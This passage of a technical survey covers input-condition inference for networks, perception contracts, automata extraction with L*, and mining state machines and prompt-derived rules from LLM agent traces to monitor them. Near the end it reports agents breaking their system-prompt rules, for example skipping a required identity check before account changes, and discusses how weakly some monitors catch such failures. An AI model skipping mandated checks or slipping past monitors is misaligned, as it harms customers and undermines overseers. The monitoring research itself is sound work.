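Jin and colleagues check the guarantee by drawing 100 random subsets of the fresh examples and passing a rule if its accuracy stays above the guaranteed level in at least 95 of them. All of AutoSpec's rules passed on all four datasets, which they take as evidence that the guarantee is reliable. But the rules for radio beams passed too, although 57% of the test examples broke them. The check uses the same definition of accuracy as the guarantee, so rules that cover few examples pass almost automatically. For the radio data, the margin is about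 0.4 points, so a rule that covers well under 0.4% of the examples would nearly always pass even if it was always wrong.

### Working backwards from the output

Another way to find an input rule is to start from a required output and calculate which inputs lead to it. For ordinary programs, Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition as the broadest condition on the inputs that guarantees a given postcondition, which is a condition on the result. If the code is "x := x + 1" and x must be at most 100 afterwards, the weakest precondition is that x is at most 99 beforehand.

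Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, apply this idea to networks. Their tool, DeepInfer, requires the output to be at least 0.95 and works back through the layers to find a condition on each input. It then monitors the network by checking inputs against these conditions, and classifies a prediction as wrong if the input's violations exceed a threshold calculated from validation data.

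A layer usually combines several inputs into one sum, so a requirement on the sum doesn't determine a separate limit for each input. DeepInfer chooses the limits with least squares, a standard method for equations without a unique solution. The resulting conditions are not a weakest precondition in Dijkstra's sense. For example, suppose a neuron computes a − b, and the result must be at least 1. Least squares gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and DeepInfer's formula keeps the direction of the inequality, so the conditions become a ≥ 0.5 and b ≥ −0.5. The inputs a = 0.5 and b = 3 satisfy both conditions, but the neuron returns −2.5.

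DeepInfer's conditions could still be useful as a monitor if they separated right predictions from wrong ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested 29 small networks on four tables of data, about diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit. For the more accurate networks, they report that DeepInfer accepted 98% of the correct predictions. But it accepted most of the wrong ones as well:

| Network | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
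|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, first network | 118 of 119 | 33 of 34 |
| House prices, first network | 145 of 147 | 127 of 145 |
| Bank customers, third network | 559 of 1,092 | 474 of 1,024 |
| Bank customers, eleventh network | 1,054 of 1,054 | 1,062 of 1,062 |
| Credit, first network | 198 of 198 | 2 of 2 |

For 24 of the 29 networks, DeepInfer accepted at least 83% of the wrong predictions. These figures are uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. For the eleventh bank network, DeepInfer accepts all 2,116 predictions in one table but only 945 in another.

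Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violated conditions and the number of wrong predictions. This correlation seems to reflect the sizes of the test sets. The 12 bank networks each made 2,116 predictions from 28 inputs, while the others made between 153 and 292 predictions from fewer inputs, so the bank networks had more violations and more errors. Among the bank networks alone, the correlation between the published totals is about −0.4.

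A later comparison was more favourable to DeepInfer. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) adapted it to images and found that it generally did better than Prophecy and a third monitor, SelfChecker. They also found the earlier results hard to reproduce, partly because DeepInfer's and SelfChecker's programs calculated measures of the same name differently. The choice of measure can decide such a comparison. On the first credit network, DeepInfer accepted every prediction and got an F1 of 99% because 198 of the 200 predictions were correct.

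*PREMAP* (2024) presents a way to compute input conditions that are provably correct. The preimage is the set of all inputs that lead to a required output. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so the method finds either a smaller set inside the preimage, where every input is guaranteed to produce the required output, or a larger set that contains the preimage.

Bollig's first network, which returns the larger of a and b, shows how this works. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the network computes ReLU(a − b) + b. Suppose the output must be at least 0.5. ReLU never returns less than the number it receives, so the output is at least (a − b) + b, which is a. The condition "a is at least 0.5" is therefore sufficient, but it covers only half of the possible inputs, while the preimage covers three quarters. To cover the rest, the method splits the inputs by whether the first neuron is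 on. The output is exactly a when the neuron is on and exactly b when it is off. Together, the two cases give the condition "a is at least 0.5 or b is at least 0.5", which is the whole preimage.

Larger networks need many more splits. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, improved the choice of neurons to split on and tightened the bounds. Their version, PREMAP2, is at least ten times as fast on control tasks and can handle convolutional networks, the kind usually used for images. It can, for example, estimate what proportion of possible stickers on a traffic sign would leave a network still able to recognize the sign.

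These conditions are reliable, but like activation rules they describe only what the network does. If the preimage of "brake" leaves out some situations in which a car should brake, a person reading the description has to notice the omission.

### Contracts for perception

People can often state what a physical system must do even if they can't define the task of the network that controls it. For example, nobody can define a lane in terms of pixels, but it is easy to require that a car stay within one metre of the lane's centre. A perception contract is a limit, derived from such a requirement, on how wrong the network's estimates may be.

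Suppose a camera network estimates the car's distance in metres from the centre of the lane, with positive numbers to the right. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half of the estimate. If the true distance is d and the estimate is y, the new distance is d − 0.5y. The new distance stays between −1 and 1 exactly when y is between 2d − 2 and 2d + 2. In the middle of the lane, the estimate may be wrong by up to two metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where d is 1, it must be between 0 and 4, so the network may overestimate the distance, but its estimate must not put the car left of the centre.

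*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a contract by two conditions. The first, correctness, requires that if the car is in a safe state and the estimate is within the allowed range, the next state is also safe. This is the same check as for an inductive invariant, with one step of driving in place of one pass through a loop. The second, conformance, requires that the network's estimates stay within the allowed range in every safe state and under all the weather and lighting conditions the contract covers.

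Researchers can prove correctness from the equations for the car and its controller. Conformance is too complicated to prove because it depends on how the scene produces a camera image and how the network processes that image, so they test it on examples. The safety proof therefore holds only if the network behaves in general as it did in the tests.

In 2023, Angello Astorga and others published a method for generating perception contracts automatically. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, this method needs an oracle it can query on chosen cases, while SpecTRA needs only existing records. Researchers have since applied such contracts to drones flying in formation and, in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), to automatic landing.

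Miao and colleagues use a contract while the car is driving, when the true state is unknown. They reverse the contract to find the true states that could have produced the current estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. If the network estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, but the true distance could be anything from 12 to 25 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 12. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe as long as the true state is always among the candidates.

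They tested the method in a driving simulator on all 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With two standard vision networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, the car left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 runs safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average.

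The 12 failures occurred because the true state was not always among the candidates. Miao and colleagues had trained another network to predict the candidates rather than deriving them from a proved contract. They trained it on about 5,000 recorded pairs of states and estimates, and on new test data its predictions included the true state only 91.2% of the time. Many of the misses must have been harmless or concentrated in a few runs, because if they were independent, a run of 100 steps would almost certainly contain one. The results also depended heavily on the controller. With the same vision networks and contract, the correction rescued all 15 unsafe runs for one controller, 12 for another and only 6 for the third.

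## Extracting automata from recurrent networks and agent traces

A perception contract covers one step of driving at a time. Other requirements concern the order of many steps. Miners for ordinary programs express these requirements as finite-state machines, and researchers have also tried to extract such machines from neural networks. Unlike a miner that receives a fixed set of traces, they can run the network on any sequence and see whether it accepts. They therefore do not have to learn from correct examples alone, where Gold's theorem limits what can be learned.

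### Learning a machine by asking questions

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine matching an unknown rule by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership question, L* asks whether the rule accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence question, it proposes a complete machine and asks whether that machine matches the rule. If it doesn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence that the machine and the rule treat differently.

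For the rule "open, any number of reads, close", L* first queries the empty sequence and each single operation. The rule accepts none of them, so the first guess is a one-state machine that rejects everything. The teacher returns "open close" as a counterexample.

The ending "close" completes a correct sequence after "open" but not at the start, so these must be two different states. L* now tries the ending "close" after every sequence it is considering, and arrives at a machine with three states. This machine doesn't distinguish the start from the situation after a mistake, so it accepts "read open close". The teacher returns that sequence, and L* adds "open close" to its list of endings:

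| Operations so far | Accepted as they are | Accepted with "close" added | Accepted with "open close" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | yes |
| open | no | yes | no |
| open close | yes | no | no |
| read | no | no | no |

No two rows are the same, so the machine needs four states. The fourth is for sequences that no ending can make valid. "Open read" gets the same answers as "open", so a read after "open" leaves the machine in the same state. The third guess is correct and allows any number of reads.

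Each counterexample adds at least one state, and no guess has more states than the smallest correct machine, so L* never needs more guesses than that machine has states. The number of membership questions grows polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples. Membership questions alone cannot identify the machine, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers.

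### What a network can and cannot answer

We answer a membership question, whether a recurrent network accepts a given sequence, by running the network on that sequence. The answer is exact because the question is about what the network accepts, not what it should accept.

In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) studied recurrent networks that assign a weight to every sequence. They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network of this kind and a probabilistic finite-state machine are equivalent, meaning that they assign the same weight to each of the infinitely many possible sequences. The proof uses the fact that such a network can simulate any computer program if its numbers have unlimited precision.

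They also proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a network gives at least a certain weight to some sequence that a given machine accepts. A verifier would have to decide this for a machine that accepts exactly the forbidden sequences.

A recurrent network's state is the list of numbers it passes from step to step. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the state has only finitely many possible values, and the comparison is possible in principle. But a state of 50 numbers with 32 bits each can take up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ values.

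### Approximating the equivalence question

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained network as the teacher for L* and approximates the network's answers to equivalence queries. The method divides the network's state space into regions and treats each region as one state of a coarse automaton. It then explores this automaton and L*'s candidate automaton in parallel, looking for two kinds of conflict between them.

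In the simpler conflict, the network accepts a sequence that the guess rejects, or the reverse, and the program returns that sequence as a counterexample. In the other, two sequences lead to the same region but to different states of the guess. L* never proposes a machine with redundant states, so some ending must distinguish the two states. The program adds this ending to both sequences and runs the network on them. If the guess is wrong about either one, that sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the program splits it.

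Every counterexample is genuine, because it comes from running the network. But even when the guess and the rougher machine agree, the network may differ from both. To avoid stopping too early, Weiss and colleagues made the first split large, with up to 1,024 regions. They also set a time limit, after which the program returns its latest guess.

The method recovered seven small standard languages of zeros and ones in under two seconds each. It also found exactly the intended machine for 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. An older method, which divides the range of every number in the network's state into equal parts, could not finish on comparable networks in 1,000 seconds, and its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

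### Errors behind a perfect test score

Weiss and colleagues trained another network to recognize simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which has an @ sign. Random sampling found none of these errors in 400 seconds. The researchers had made invalid examples by altering valid addresses, so the test set probably had the same gaps as the training set.

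The extracted machine was not useful. After about three minutes it had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could describe what this network had learned. The counterexamples exposed the network's errors only because the researchers could check them against a written pattern for valid addresses. The network had classified other counterexamples, such as "@@y.net", correctly, and those revealed mistakes in L*'s guess.

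They also tried balanced parentheses, which no finite-state machine can recognize at every depth of nesting. Each guess was right up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. For one network, the method reached depth 8 in 400 seconds, while random sampling reached depth 2. The method also found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training sequences.

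### Transformers

Each position in a transformer can draw directly on the others, so the model doesn't pass a state from one item to the next. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, still applied the same method, treating the numbers just before the final output calculation as the state. They trained small one-layer transformers on sequences of 32 symbols from seven simple languages, three times per language, and tested them on sequences of 100 symbols. The extraction returned the intended machine in 19 of the 21 runs.

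This result is misleading for one language, parity, which contains the sequences with an odd number of ones. The transformers made their first mistake on it after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of the long sequences they were right only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet in two of the three runs the extraction returned the correct machine for parity, presumably because the approximate check never tested sequences long enough to reveal the network's errors. Someone who looked only at the machine would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the rule.

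In other runs, the extraction did explain a failure. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on correct sequences, and the machines extracted from several of them lacked the state for sequences that no continuation can make correct. For the language of sequences that contain only ones, the machine without that state has a single state, which accepts everything. No training sequence contained a zero, so the network was never trained to reject one. Specification miners that learn only from correct examples have the same difficulty, but here it affects the training of the network.

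They also found a flaw in a common measure, sequence accuracy, which treats a sequence as rejected as soon as the network marks one symbol as invalid. A network that marks the wrong symbol and then continues as if the sequence were still valid gets a perfect score, even though it has learned a different language.

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first approximate the transformer with a model that, unlike the transformer, has a state, and then apply L* to that model. Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted states belong to the intermediate model and not to the transformer.

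L* would be hard to apply to the text of a large language model because L* has to query every possible next symbol at each state, and these models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of word fragments. The set of tools such a model can use is much smaller.

### State machines from agent traces

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching a database, and reads the result before choosing the next one. The harness is the surrounding software, which supplies the tools and instructions. Each run leaves a log of messages and tool calls, much like a trace of a network server's library calls.

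Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, mined state machines from twelve public datasets of such logs, covering tasks such as programming, web browsing and customer service. They labeled each message, usually with the tool name or message type, which produced 6 to 42 labels per dataset. They then built a prefix tree, as k-tails does, but merged all states reached by the same label, so each machine has one state per label plus a start state, or 7 to 43 states. Finally, they removed every transition that occurred only once, unless it was the only way out of its state.

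For the traces "open read close" and "open read read close", merging in this way gives the rule that k-tails could not find with any value of k: an open, one or more reads, and a close. (The final step would remove the repeated read, because it occurs only once in so small a log.)

The disadvantage is that the machine's state depends only on the latest action. Suppose a customer-service agent must verify a customer's identity before changing an account. In some traces it verifies the customer, looks up the account and changes it. In others it only looks up the account and answers a question. Both lookups lead to the same state, so the machine also accepts a trace in which the agent looks up an account and changes it without verifying the customer.

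On new traces, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in every dataset. On the eight datasets of real runs used for predicting failure, they also rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces, so they do not simply accept any sequence. They did worse when Cho and colleagues deleted one action from a trace, rejecting between 61% and 98% of the altered traces, depending on the dataset.

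### Predicting which runs will fail

Cho and colleagues also tried to predict whether a run would fail. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Scoring runs by how well the machine could follow them gave an AUROC of about 0.5, the same as guessing, so failed runs are not usually ones the machine rejects.

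They therefore trained a classifier on details of each run's path through the machine, such as how often it visited each state, how long its messages were in each state and how unusual its transitions were. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94 on the eight datasets of real runs and 0.70 on a synthetic dataset.

Part of this success comes from information available without a machine. On the dataset from SWE-agent, a programming agent, the classifier scored 0.80, while simple statistics such as run length and the count of each action scored 0.72. Another comparison used the same type of classifier for both and a fuller set of statistics about the sequence. There, the machine scored 0.81 and the statistics 0.79.

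A simpler monitor for SWE-agent flags a run if it keeps returning to the same states. It fires after 32% of the run on average and catches 95.5% of failures. Of the runs it flags, 85.9% fail, which is only slightly more than the 84.3% of all runs that fail. Out of 1,000 runs, 843 would fail and the monitor would flag about 805 of them. It would also flag about 132 of the 157 successful runs, so stopping every flagged run would lose more than 80% of the successes. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run gives a slightly higher F-measure, 0.914 compared with the monitor's 0.904.

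### Whether the machine describes the model

Three of the datasets come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Each contains runs by four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each dataset, Cho and colleagues built one machine from all four models' traces that could follow essentially every step of each model's runs.

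This is partly because each model had contributed to the machine. A stricter test is to build a machine from one model's traces and try it on the other models' traces. On average, these machines could follow 96.2% of the steps in the airline tasks, 97.2% in the shop tasks and 99.0% in the telecom tasks. Cho and colleagues conclude that, within these tasks, the harness shapes the machine more than the language model does.

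The mined rule may then describe the tools rather than the model, just as "a program calls socket before bind" describes the socket library. For example, every model may look up a reservation before cancelling it because the cancellation tool needs a number that only the lookup provides. In that case, the rule could still hold if someone replaced the model with a much less careful one, but fail if someone added a tool.

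The models still differ in how often they take each path. Classifiers trained to predict one model's failures averaged an AUROC of 0.88 on other runs of that model, but 0.79 on runs of other models.

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found lasting differences between models in a much wider sample. They collected 345,667 agent runs and analyzed 27,803 of them, from 80 models and 50 harnesses. They measured 318 features of each run, such as how often one kind of action followed another and which kinds of words the agent used. They then subtracted the estimated effects of the task and the harness. Seventy-nine features were stable within a task, reasonably consistent across tasks and different between models. The last condition was fairly weak, since the model had to account for only 10% of the remaining variation.

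The two findings are compatible. Cho and colleagues' machine records which action can follow which, and the tools largely determine that. Zhao and colleagues mainly measured how often a model does something and how it writes, and the model's own habits can affect these more.

### Turning free text into events

Cho and colleagues wrote separate labelling rules for each dataset. Such rules are easy to write when every action has a tool's name, but many agents type commands and receive output as free text. For SWE-agent, the researchers had to sort 175 different commands into seven groups.

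*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this job, in three stages. The model first reads the runs and proposes categories for the actions and for the results. It then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it goes through each run again and gives every step one label for the action and one for the result. For a programming agent, two differently worded commands that run the tests might both get the action label "run tests", with "tests pass" or "tests fail" as the result label.

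The Alergia algorithm then merges states that have similar continuations with similar probabilities, much as Ammons and colleagues' version of k-tails did. Unlike Cho and colleagues' method, Alergia can keep two states for the same action if the runs continue differently, so it could in principle distinguish a lookup that follows verification from one that doesn't.

The labels limit what the miner can find. If the language model puts "asks the customer to confirm" and "informs the customer" in the same category, no later step can discover a rule about confirmation. An inconsistent label also looks like a change in the agent's behaviour.

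### Taking the rules from the prompt

Unlike most neural networks, an agent usually has written instructions, in its system prompt, that state what it should do. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from the system prompt and tool descriptions and checks traces against them. A language model lists only the rules that these texts explicitly state. For the airline tasks in τ²-bench, it found 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order or combination of actions. Language models then judge whether each trace follows the rules and give scores from 0 to 100.

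Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench traces from three models released in 2024 and 2025. The benchmark itself checks only the outcome, meaning the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome in 58 traces, and AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 of them, or 83%. The models broke different rules:

| Violations found | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 140 traces | GPT-4.1, 144 traces | o4-mini, 140 traces |
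|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Made a subjective comment | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Called several tools at once | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Skipped a required identity check | 0 | 0 | 7 |

A miner that treated common behaviour as correct would get the first rule wrong for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke it in 128 of its 140 traces. Cho and colleagues' machines could not represent this violation, because any message that contains a tool call is labelled with only the tool's name. A skipped identity check is a missing step, the kind of change those machines were worst at detecting.

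Many of the violations did little harm. In one trace, the agent cancelled the correct two flights but told the customer that the itinerary now made more sense, which broke a rule against subjective comments. In 11 cases, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of calling the required calculator. Sharma and colleagues note that prompts seldom distinguish binding rules from advice, so a person still has to decide which violations matter.

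The scores predict task success only moderately well. The score for the output rules predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.68, and a cutoff of 65 flagged 48% of the failed traces. Some failures, such as a wrong entry in the database, may not be visible in the conversation. An agent can also fail the task while following every rule.

Evidence about AgentPex's mistakes comes from small manual checks in the telecom tasks. All 13 reported violations that people inspected were real, but a sample of 13 would contain no false ones about 5% of the time even if 20% of all reported violations were false. People checked only two outputs that AgentPex had judged compliant, which is too few to show how often it misses violations. Of ten extracted rules, nine matched the prompt and one left out a condition, which can make a rule too strict. Nine of ten prompt passages inspected appeared in the extracted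 rules.

AgentPex can also count one mistake twice, because it may list the same instruction as both a rule about output and a rule about the order of actions. Sharma and colleagues ran the judges only once per trace, so they don't know how much the scores vary between runs.

Some of AgentPex's standards come from a predicted plan instead of the prompt. For each task, a language model predicts the steps the agent should take, and AgentPex lowers the score if the agent deviates from them. In the trace with the two cancelled flights, AgentPex penalized the agent for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. The second lookup may be good practice, but the requirement was the language model's guess about what the agent should do.
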